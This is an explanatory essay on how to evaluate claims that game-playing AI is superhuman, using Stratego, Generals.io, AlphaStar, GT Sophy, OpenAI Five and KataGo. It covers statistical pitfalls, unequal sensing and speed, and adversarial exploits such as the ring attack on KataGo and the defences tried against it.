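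Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. The team spread the match over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. They paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and told him the program would not adapt to his play. If the games had been independent, the one-sided p-value for this score would have been about 0.00026, but Sokota and colleagues say the games were far from independent because Niemeijer changed his approach during the match.

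The team also tested Ataraxos against a wider range of people. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. The team trained another version for Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, and it won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. These samples compensate for each other's weaknesses. The match tested the program against the best player under good conditions, while the demonstration games tested it against a variety of styles but with no control over how seriously people played.

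### A thousand games of Generals.io

The Generals.io agent has the largest ladder record among these programs. In this game, two players expand their armies over a grid they can only partly see, and each tries to capture the other's general. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, with only wins and losses as its reward. In two months on the public ladder in 2026, it won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%), using the same network throughout.

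A win percentage depends heavily on the opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that its agent won 88% of its games against humans rated below 80 and 70% against those rated 100 or more. DeepNash won 84% of its matches and came third, while Ataraxos scored 85% against the strongest player in the game. The 88%, 84% and 85% figures are almost equal, but they represent very different levels of achievement.

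The agent played 249 of its 1,147 rated games, more than a fifth, against one person, who plays as Mithraaaa and under two other names. The published margin of error of 2.2 points is calculated as if all the games were independent. If the correlation between games against the same opponent were 0.05, those 249 games would count as only about 19 independent games when measuring the agent against the field.

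Repeated games against Mithraaaa do measure how the agent compares with that player. Including a few games after the two months, the agent leads Mithraaaa 189–67. It leads shimatetsu, the other of the two strongest humans, 32–18. The community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time, and equal players would produce a record as lopsided as 189–67 less than once in 10¹⁴ tries. That record is therefore the best evidence for the developers' claim that the agent is superhuman, although it comes from one opponent. The 32–18 record also supports the claim, but much more weakly.

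### How secure the agent's first place is

The agent's ten weekly first places count as a single result because each week's standings build on the last. The site reset its ratings once, in early May, but the same network kept playing mostly the same leading humans.

The developers ran a more informative test on all 173,776 ranked games from the period. They grouped the games by day, drew 62 days at random with repeats allowed, and recalculated everyone's Elo rating from those days alone. They repeated this 20,000 times. Another player caught up with the agent in 0.3% of the draws when each rating reflected about 40 recent games, in 6% when it reflected about 20, and in 25% when it reflected about ten.

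The agent ranked first on the actual record under every setting, so the only doubt is how easily chance could have produced its lead. The developers put most weight on the slowest setting, which FIDE uses for its strongest players. They published the results for all three settings and acknowledge that they chose the period and the method of analysis after the event.

### What ladders gain and what they lose

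A ladder supplies publicly recorded games in numbers that no invited match can equal, against people who were going to play anyway.

In exchange, the developers give up most of their control over the opponents. The Generals.io agent played against 173 accounts, but some people use several. The developers merged accounts only when the owner had confirmed the link, so they don't know exactly how many people the agent played. How often it faced the strongest humans depended on the site's matchmaking and who was online. Gravon requires players who want a ranking to face opponents of similar strength regularly, which protects against easy wins but doesn't guarantee games against the very best.

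Opponents' effort is harder to measure than their identity. A human who loses a ladder game loses only a few rating points, and people play these games when they are tired or trying something new. Eleven of the agent's 1,147 rated games contain no moves. Excluding them could change its win rate by less than a percentage point, but nobody can count the games in which the opponent was distracted. Casual play by opponents makes the agent look stronger than it is. This shouldn't affect its rank much if people play just as casually against each other, so first place on a ladder is usually more trustworthy than a win rate.

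### Why matches against top professionals are rare

The obvious remedy is to pay many leading experts to play long matches, but developers seldom do it because of the cost. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells poker training software, explain in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that top professionals can earn a lot at high-stakes tables, so a research team has to offer them at least as much. The team also has to keep paying them for weeks, because luck has too much effect on the results of shorter poker matches.

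DeepStack's records show that the professionals spent an average of 37 seconds thinking per hand, so 3,000 hands took about 31 hours of thought. At that pace, detecting an edge of 50 mbb without AIVAT would take about 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. AIVAT reduces that to roughly 300 hours, which is still a lot to ask of one person. Games without such noise require less playing time. Niemeijer earned $1,300 for his 20 games, but he is the only player with his record, so a match against him depends on his agreeing to play.

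Training has meanwhile become cheap in some games. The prize pool for Libratus's four opponents was many times what it later cost to train Ataraxos. A team with a small budget can now build a strong agent but may be unable to afford a proper test against people.

Many researchers therefore use other programs as opponents. Provost and colleagues offer their company's poker program as one, and had 14 general-purpose models play 5,000 hands each against it, at a total cost of about $5,200. The best model lost 160 mbb per hand after AIVAT's correction. Provost and colleagues call their program superhuman, but the match they cite as evidence is a 150,000-hand win over another program, Slumbot.

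## Whether human and machine played under the same conditions

A long enough match shows which side is stronger, but not whether the winner made better decisions or had better access to the game. A program can read exact positions from the game's software while a person estimates them from a screen. It may also see the whole map at once, react within a few hundredths of a second and never misclick. These differences hardly matter in chess or Go, where both players see the whole board and take turns. In real-time contests they can decide the result, as critics said of AlphaDogfight, where the program always had exact data on an aircraft that the pilot had to find by eye.

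The best-documented dispute of this kind is about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. Each plays one of three "races", Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which need different strategies. A player who controls individual soldiers well can defeat a larger army, so giving commands quickly and accurately is a big advantage.

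### AlphaStar's ten wins

AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. DeepMind then trained many versions against each other in a league and picked the most effective ones to face professionals. On 12 December 2018, the program beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. TLO was a professional Zerg player, but he had to play Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. A week later, after more training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. MaNa specialized in Protoss, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) places him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

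DeepMind announced both results on 24 January 2019 and argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking or reactions. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to respond. But it received a list of every visible unit on the whole map, so it did not have to move the game's camera as people must. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar still shifted its attention about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals, and that a new version with a camera was almost as strong in internal tests.

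Five days later, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

The format also favoured the program. The two professionals faced a different agent in each of their 11 games, including MaNa's later game, so a player who spotted a weakness in one game could not be sure the next agent would share it.

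### What the action counts hid

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the recorded commands for AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa 270. Even in each player's busiest five seconds, MaNa seemed faster, at 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495.

MaNa reached his five-second peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won the game, by moving units separately, concentrating fire on the most vulnerable enemies and lifting other enemies off the ground to disable them.

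Korzekwa played two matches against the game's built-in opponent to test how much idle clicking can distort a player's average actions per minute (APM). He averaged 50 APM playing normally and 130 when he added pointless commands, and did about equally well in both matches. Professionals' fast bursts can also contain many easy commands. The champion Serral once made 100 actions in ten seconds, but about a third of them came from holding down a key.

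To find a fairer comparison, Korzekwa reviewed 15 recorded games between professionals and separated peak action rates in combat from those outside it. The table gives his figures and the equivalent number of actions in five seconds.

| Player and situation | Peak APM over five seconds | Actions in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat, frequent peaks | 550–600 | 46–50 |
| Professionals in combat, typical peaks | 200–350 | 17–29 |
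| Professionals in combat, the most he could confidently confirm | 400–450 | 33–38 |
| Professional winner with the lowest combat peak | 215 | 18 |
| AlphaStar in combat, lowest peak in a win over MaNa | Just under 500 | About 41 |

In the five games, AlphaStar had 14 five-second stretches of combat in which it averaged more than 400 actions per minute, and it made no wasted or inaccurate clicks. Korzekwa concluded that its speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed.

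He didn't call the question settled. Deciding which commands belong to a battle takes judgement, and he is not an expert player. His fastest human examples were also the hardest to classify, because the players were mixing combat orders with orders to train new units. The software he used could misplace events by a few seconds, a serious error in a five-second window. Nobody knew how much speed can make up for poor strategy, or the reverse, so even a perfect count wouldn't show how the games would have gone at human speed.

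His evidence is still better than DeepMind's averages, because it measures speed when speed decides games. TLO's later comments to Rock Paper Shotgun also support it. He said AlphaStar's play before DeepMind tightened its limits was "a little bit degenerate", often relying on a single type of unit and one perfectly executed attack. After the change, he saw more varied strategies.

### Why MaNa won in January

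During the announcement on 24 January, MaNa played a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. He won by finding a mistake in how the program managed its units and getting it to repeat that mistake. Korzekwa offers three explanations for the loss, with different implications for the December results.

The program may have lost because of the camera, which forced it to spend actions on looking around and to remember what was happening elsewhere. Korzekwa noticed that it handled events on opposite sides of the map less well and split its army less readily. If the camera explains the loss, the full view had been an important advantage in December.

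The camera version may also have needed more training. It had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. The agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long as the camera version, and they lost 94% of their league games against the agents that later beat MaNa. That gap of nearly 480 Elo points could explain a loss even if the camera made no difference.

Alternatively, the December agents may have had the same flaw, and MaNa needed six games to find it. If so, the 5–0 score made the agents' decisions look better than they were.

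Korzekwa thinks the first two explanations are more likely but finds the third hard to dismiss. We can't tell from a single game which is right, because the camera, the training time and MaNa's experience all changed at once. The loss does weaken DeepMind's argument from its internal ratings, which had put the camera agent well above MaNa's level. Those ratings came from games against other programs, which may never have used MaNa's tactic.

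Later that year, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported a more controlled test, comparing two agents that had only learned to imitate people. The agent with a full view beat the game's strongest standard built-in opponent 96% of the time, and the one with a camera won 87% of the time. That difference corresponds to about 220 Elo points, so the camera was a real handicap, at least for agents at this early stage of training.

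### The ladder ratings

DeepMind then changed the conditions and tested AlphaStar on the European ladder, where about 90,000 ranked players were active. Players chose whether to take part in the experiment, but they didn't know which opponents were AlphaStar. The program now played all three races, on four maps, through a camera-like view. It could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues warn that this count is hard to convert into the actions per minute that the game reports.

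After 44 days of training, the final version won 61 of 90 games and earned the following ratings on the ladder's Elo-like scale.

| Race | Games won | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 |

All three ratings fell within Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region, and above 99.8% of ranked players, but they did not show that AlphaStar was superhuman. TLO's rating averaged 6,336, slightly higher than AlphaStar's best, although he had lost to it 5–0 under the earlier conditions. With 30 games per race, each rating has a margin of error of roughly 250 to 300 points, so the gap is too small to tell which of the two was stronger.

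The tighter limits were not the only reason for the change. TLO had played the 2018 match outside his specialty, and the ladder version had to handle three races and several maps instead of one of each. But the ladder result is the better measure of how AlphaStar's decisions compared with people's, and it suggests that AlphaStar was a very strong player that people could still beat. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* quotes Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs, saying AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

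Even these conditions weren't equal. AlphaStar still received lists of units instead of an image and could select any group of its units directly. It could also target places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can, though it was less accurate than a person within the view. The anonymity also failed after 50 games of an earlier test, when players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games. According to Scientific American, they then watched the replays and saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a human.

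Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's peak action rates were much lower than those of its human opponents. This comparison has the same weakness as the averages of January 2019. One of the human readings is 4,166 effective actions per minute, or nearly 70 a second, which nobody can produce with separate keystrokes. On average, AlphaStar was slightly faster than its opponents with all three races. Vinyals and colleagues don't separate combat from the rest of the game, so Korzekwa's main question remains open. In some replays that players had attributed to AlphaStar, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 APM, none of them in combat.

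TLO approved the conditions and said the program's control no longer felt superhuman. He helped set the limits and is a co-author of the paper, so his approval is expert but not independent. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers.

The developers also retrained the agent from the start with different action limits. Halving the limit lowered its rating by only four Elo points, while cutting it to a tenth lowered it by almost 400. Removing the limit also lowered the rating, by about 150 points. The developers suspect that an agent with unlimited actions spends its training perfecting small manoeuvres and learns fewer strategies. But these agents trained for a short time and were rated against other programs, so the test can't show how much speed had helped against MaNa.

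### Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), a program that drives in Sony's realistic racing game *Gran Turismo Sport*, is a useful comparison because its developers directly tested one of its advantages. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*.

GT Sophy received data from the game instead of the image on the screen. The data included precise coordinates for the edges of the track, the load and slip of each tyre, and the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars. It could sense cars behind it as clearly as those in front, whereas a person has to check a mirror or change the view. The human drivers had the advantage of seeing the kerbs and the surface beyond the edge of the track, which the program could sense only by driving on them. They could also change gear and adjust the traction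 control, which the program couldn't. The program updated its steering and pedal settings ten times a second, while the players' wheels and pedals sent updates 60 times a second.

The largest gap was in reaction time. GT Sophy responded in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, while the developers cite 200 to 250 milliseconds as common for professional athletes. They therefore trained new versions that received their information 100, 200 or 250 milliseconds late. All three still lapped the test track faster than any human.

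This is strong evidence that fast reactions weren't necessary for a superhuman lap. The program learned to drive with the delay, so its success shows what the method can achieve at human reaction speed. But the test involved one car alone on one track, where a driver who knows the track can plan each corner in advance. A delay matters much more when another car brakes unexpectedly, and the developers didn't repeat the team races with delayed agents.

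In July 2021, four copies of the racing program GT Sophy raced against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers on three tracks, with double points for the last race. The humans won 86–70. The developers then changed the training and enlarged the network, and in October the program won 104–52. Its reactions were faster than a person's in both matches, so reaction speed can't explain why it lost the first and won the second. Unless the human drivers had become much worse, the improvement must have come mostly from better driving and racing tactics.

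### The League of Legends challenge

Elon Musk proposed stricter limits in November 2025, when he challenged the world champions T1 to a match against Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI. They would play *League of Legends*, in which two teams of five fight over a map that neither team can see in full. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the model would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with 20/20 vision, and would react and click no faster than a professional.

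If the model also had to use a mouse and keyboard, these terms would remove AlphaStar's list of units and its ability to select them directly, two advantages it kept even on the ladder. The terms are also much stricter than the ones OpenAI Five had when it won at *Dota 2*, a similar game. Vinyals and colleagues note that OpenAI Five played with simplified rules and a limited choice of characters, had some hand-written parts, and didn't have to use a camera view.

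The published terms still leave gaps. They limit clicking speed but not accuracy. The proposal also doesn't address the possibility that five copies of a model could share everything they see at once, while five human players have to talk to each other.

T1 accepted, and its star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December 2025 that he believed his team could win. International Business Times reported in April 2026 that the match still had no date. As of early October 2026, there was no public report that it had taken place, so the challenge is so far evidence only of xAI's confidence.

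### What a fair comparison should report

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare people with machines. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone separates competence, what a system knows or can work out, from performance, what it shows under particular conditions. A difference in scores may come from the conditions alone. He writes mainly about image recognition, where machines can fail in ways that look absurd to people. He suggests that researchers limit machines as humans are limited, limit humans as machines are limited, or give each side a version of the task that suits it.

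AlphaStar's camera limited the machine. The human's conditions could be changed instead, for instance by letting MaNa pause the game to give his orders. No developer in these contests appears to have tried that, although it would show directly how much of the gap came from time pressure. Firestone's distinction also helps avoid unfair conclusions about machines. An agent that loses after a week of practice with a new camera may have sound strategies that it can't yet carry out.

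Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, the scores people get on tests also given to AI models, and found that most were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of superhuman performance. Their checklist covers how researchers chose the people, how many took part, what instructions, time and tools they had, and how they were paid. For AlphaStar's first match, the most important entry would have been that TLO wasn't playing his usual race.

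For a real-time game, these standards call for a report that lists everything each side could sense and do. It should give the whole range of reaction times instead of an average, and break down action rates by situation, because a rate for a whole match hides the rate during battles. It should also record how much the humans had practised against the program and whether they faced the same agent each time.

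Above all, developers should remove the machine's advantages one at a time, retrain it under each condition, and test the result against people. Wurman and colleagues retrained their agent without its reaction-time advantage and compared its lap times with human records. Vinyals and colleagues retrained theirs with a restricted camera and with limits on its actions, but tested the results only against other programs. The full test is expensive because each added condition requires another series of games with experts, but without it, people can only debate fairness based on their opinions of replays.

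### When speed counts as a capability

There is a good argument against slowing machines down at all if the question is what they can do in the world, since speed is part of that. A company that buys an automated trader, or an air force that buys an autonomous fighter, won't add a delay to be fair to people. On this view, AlphaStar's ten wins in December 2018 were real wins, and the later limits only made the program less useful.

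A related argument is that speed and skill are hard to separate even in people. MaNa could perform more than 600 actions a minute, so his hands weren't the main limit on his combat speed. He also had to decide what each unit should do. Professionals are better than amateurs partly because years of practice have made these decisions almost instant, so a program that decides even faster has more of the same skill. This is a fair point about the rate of commands, but it doesn't cover accuracy, because a person who has chosen the right target still has to hit it with a mouse in a crowded battle.

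Vinyals and colleagues note that earlier StarCraft programs took tens of thousands of actions per minute or saw the whole map, and still couldn't beat even strong amateurs. AlphaStar was much slower than those programs and much better, so it must have learned a good deal about the game. The dispute is about whether that knowledge was enough to beat MaNa without a speed advantage.

Korzekwa replies that everyone already knew computers could do familiar things faster than people. Someone trying to judge the progress of AI would learn something new from a program that makes better decisions. He thinks AlphaStar shows either that AI can plan ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or that StarCraft requires less of these abilities than people had assumed.

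The right comparison therefore depends on what we want to forecast. The ladder ratings are more informative than the 5–0 scores for forecasting how well machines will reason. A comparison meant to forecast practical effects should let the machine keep its speed, which it would also have in real use, but shouldn't automatically give it an exact list of every visible unit. StarCraft's software supplied that list, whereas a robot on a battlefield or a car in traffic has to build its own from noisy sensors.

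## Whether the win holds once people study the machine

MaNa beat AlphaStar in January 2019 by finding a mistake that the program's earlier wins had not revealed and getting the program to repeat it. A match score reflects only what the opponents happened to try, and most opponents have neither the time nor the access to search for a weakness. The score therefore doesn't measure how an agent would do against a prepared opponent, and some of the strongest game programs have done very badly against one.

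### Average strength and exploitability

Exploitability is how much an opponent who has studied an agent can win against it. More exactly, it is how far the agent's best possible opponent can exceed the game's minimax value, the average result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. Every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has such a value.

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the minimax value is zero. A player guarantees this value by choosing each throw a third of the time. An agent might instead throw rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%.

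| Opponent always throws | Agent wins | Agent loses | Agent's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 50% | 30% | +0.20 |
| Rock | 30% | 20% | +0.10 |
| Paper | 20% | 50% | −0.30 |

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors on a ranked ladder, where a win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth −1. It throws rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. If the other players throw scissors 60% of the time, rock 30% and paper 10%, the agent gains an average of 0.12 points per game and climbs the rankings. Anyone who watches it for a while will switch to paper and gain an average of 0.30 points per game against it. This is the agent's exploitability, the most an opponent can gain per game on average. An agent that chose evenly among the three throws would have zero exploitability, but it would only break even against everyone and would rank lower.

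In large games such as Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, nobody can calculate the best possible opponent for an agent. Researchers instead train a second agent to beat the first and record how often it wins. That win rate is a minimum for the first agent's exploitability, since a better attacker might win more often. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that the first agent is hard to exploit.

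### How self-play leaves gaps

Self-play removes the weaknesses that an agent's copies can find. An agent trains on an unusual position only if its games lead there. If it misjudges that position, so does its opponent, which is a copy of it. Neither copy tries to reach the position or exploits the other's mistake in entering it, so the game results don't correct the error.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* measures the problem in Connect Four, where a solver can calculate who should win from any position. The player about to move went on to win from 117 (14%) of 814 losing positions, because its opponent, a copy of the same network, missed the win. Training on such games teaches the network to rate losing positions as good.

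There were reasons to hope this would matter less at the highest level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. It also cites an argument that real games like Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as players improve.

Cycles do occur among trained agents in practice, however. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for the official Pokémon tournament format, in which each player brings six creatures and uses four in a battle. When every agent used the same team, agent A beat agent B 83–17, B beat C 83–17, and C beat A 62–38. B had the highest Elo rating of all the agents tested, yet lost heavily to A, which was rated third.

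Angliss and colleagues then took their highest-rated agent at each of four levels of team variety and trained an exploiter against it. Each exploiter started from a network that imitated human players, because one that started from random play might never have won a game to learn from. After 3 million training steps, each exploiter was winning about 100% of its games.

The best of those four agents had also done well against people. It won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But strong players learned to beat it over successive games, so its results would have looked best in a short match.

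### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI tested for this weakness on a much larger scale. Its program OpenAI Five played *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. The program learned by playing against itself for ten months, facing its current version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the heroes and equipment were also varied at random, to prepare the program for the range of strategies that people use.

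The program played a reduced form of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought its equipment, chose the order in which heroes gained abilities, and ran the courier that delivers items.

Players had already beaten OpenAI's earlier one-on-one bot, which one professional called "unbeatable". *More on Dota 2* describes how visitors to a tournament played more than 1,000 games against that bot, trying to beat it by any means. One trick that worked was to repeatedly lure the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player until dozens of them were following. In August 2018, OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against a strong human team but lost the third game, for which the audience had deliberately given it bad heroes (OpenAI, 2018).

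On 13 April 2019, Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG also targeted Five's supposed weaknesses, early ambushes and randomness, by opening with an unorthodox line-up. The first game was close until Five began to seek out team fights and kept winning them.

Five days later, OpenAI opened the program to the public in an event called the Arena. From 18 to 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. By OpenAI's count, Five won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games that it won, some before the main game had begun. Excluding those games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 wins and 42 losses).

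Five's 42 losses matter more than its 99.4% win rate. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that Five played 459 games before anyone beat it, and Vice's *We will win* names Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, as the first winners. Of the 29 teams that beat Five, one won ten times and the other 28 shared 32 wins, so at least 24 teams won exactly once.

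Ten wins are too many to be luck, since a team with a 1% chance in each game would win ten or more out of 100 less than once in ten million tries. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Vice that the human teams had worked together to win. He said they used every weakness, including some in the scripted parts, slowly built up resources, and never gave Five a fair fight.

Brockman also told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. That seems right, since a simple trick would have spread quickly among players who were sharing notes. But the Arena lasted only four days and OpenAI was retiring Five as a competitor, so nobody found out how many teams could have learned to win regularly, or what weaknesses an agent trained to beat Five would have found.

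### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained such an agent against the Go program KataGo, which they chose because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human.

The attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When ordinary self-play programs search ahead, they choose the opponent's moves the same way they choose their own. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It could query the network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

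An attacker that loses every game learns very little, so it started against early, weaker versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched further ahead. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

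The first successful attacker beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers added a rule about when KataGo could pass, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the repaired program and got a very different attacker.

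The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still won 36 of 50 games against the original KataGo with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The weakness involves groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring at this stage but plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

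KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network evaluates a group's safety with a local method that fails on larger shapes. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of a specific fault by comparing two positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The network processed both positions similarly through its 25th layer, but a few channels in the 26th diverged sharply.

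The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it otherwise plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. These results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, which was not supposed to happen at the highest levels of skill in Go.

### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack himself, without computer help during play. On the Go server KGS, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the team. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

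His wins show that the attack doesn't depend on a precise sequence of moves that only a computer could find. People have also applied the attack to other opponents much better than the attacking program did. Other players have since used it against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, while the attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero.

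KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs had practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Years of ordinary play had not exposed a flaw that a person could use to win nine games in ten, so four days in the Arena look like a weak test.

### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo began training on games that started from ring positions. These games made up only 0.08% of its self-play, but by May 2023 the old attacker had lost all 50 of its games against a new version that used just 32 visits. After more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

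In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further and tried two others. They trained new attackers against each defence after it was in place. The table lists the main results.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
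| Same, with examples of both new attacks, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Ring, crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. One of KataGo's inputs marks moves this rule makes illegal, so the program has the information it needs.

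The second defence was an arms race in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against that version, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had already met, provided it searched with at least 16 visits. Almost every new attack was another form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that people see only subtle differences between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend against.

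For the third defence, they replaced the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu's explanation suggested that a vision transformer might do better because it can relate distant points directly. They trained one from scratch and estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games, and the original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5%. Convolution therefore isn't the cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one.

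### Shin Jin-seo's two stones

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul in July 2026, but he began each game with two of his own stones already on the board. The Korea Times puts the value of this head start at 18.5 points and his estimated chance of winning the deciding game at 99% before the first move. KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations within its 20-second limit.

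| Game | Result for Shin | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Lost | Not reported |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had studied KataGo for months, and his preparation showed in the second game. KataGo opened with an unusually long and complicated corner sequence, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error. The sequence settled a quarter of the board. He had said he would avoid fighting as much as possible, but Korea JoongAng Daily reports that on move 102 he cut KataGo's large central group in two and won the battle that followed. He said afterwards that he made the cut only because he had time left on his clock.

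Neither newspaper reports that Shin tried the ring attack. He seems to have won by playing good Go and protecting his lead, so his match is better evidence of how far ahead KataGo is than of its blind spots. Many experts had thought even one win would be a success for him, and some analysts had thought he might need six stones. Shin said the result didn't compare with Lee Sedol's single win against AlphaGo in an even game. He also doubted that he could win consistently on these terms, which fits the very wide interval for a 2–1 score.

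### What a handicap can measure

A match on even terms is a poor way to measure a large gap, because the weaker side hardly ever wins. A player who would beat a program once in 200 such games is about 400 Elo points stronger than one who would beat it once in 2,000. But over 100 games, the first would have a 61% chance of winning none and the second a 95% chance, so both would probably lose every game.

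A handicap makes the results informative again. The organizers can adjust it until each side wins about half the games, and the handicap then measures the gap in strength. Shin might break even at two stones while another professional needs four, and no match of reasonable length without a handicap could show that difference.

If the head start was worth 18.5 points, KataGo won back about 14 of them in the second game and 7 in the third. These figures are rough, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to make the lead safer.

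A handicap can also make the program play worse than it would in an even game. Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it was "too perfect" and took no desperate risks when it was behind. Self-play could cause this, because a program that trains only against equals gains little from setting traps that an equal would see. Strong human players routinely set such traps when they give a weaker player two stones.

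A handicap also doesn't measure one fixed gap between humans and the program. Pelrine won while giving a KataGo bot nine stones, and Shin, a much stronger player, needed to receive two. If handicaps measured only playing strength, these would put Pelrine about eleven stones above the best player in the world. The two faced different versions, and KataGo had trained against Pelrine's method by the time Shin played it, but most of the difference comes from Pelrine trying to exploit a weakness in the program while Shin played ordinary Go. Only Shin's handicap therefore measures KataGo's lead in ordinary play.

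### Superhuman play and perfect play

Any agent that falls short of perfect play can make mistakes, and the label "superhuman" doesn't measure how far short it falls. After OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch with the final settings. It used about a fifth as much compute and beat the final version of Five more than 98% of the time. The program that beat OG was therefore more than 670 Elo points below what the same method could reach two months later.

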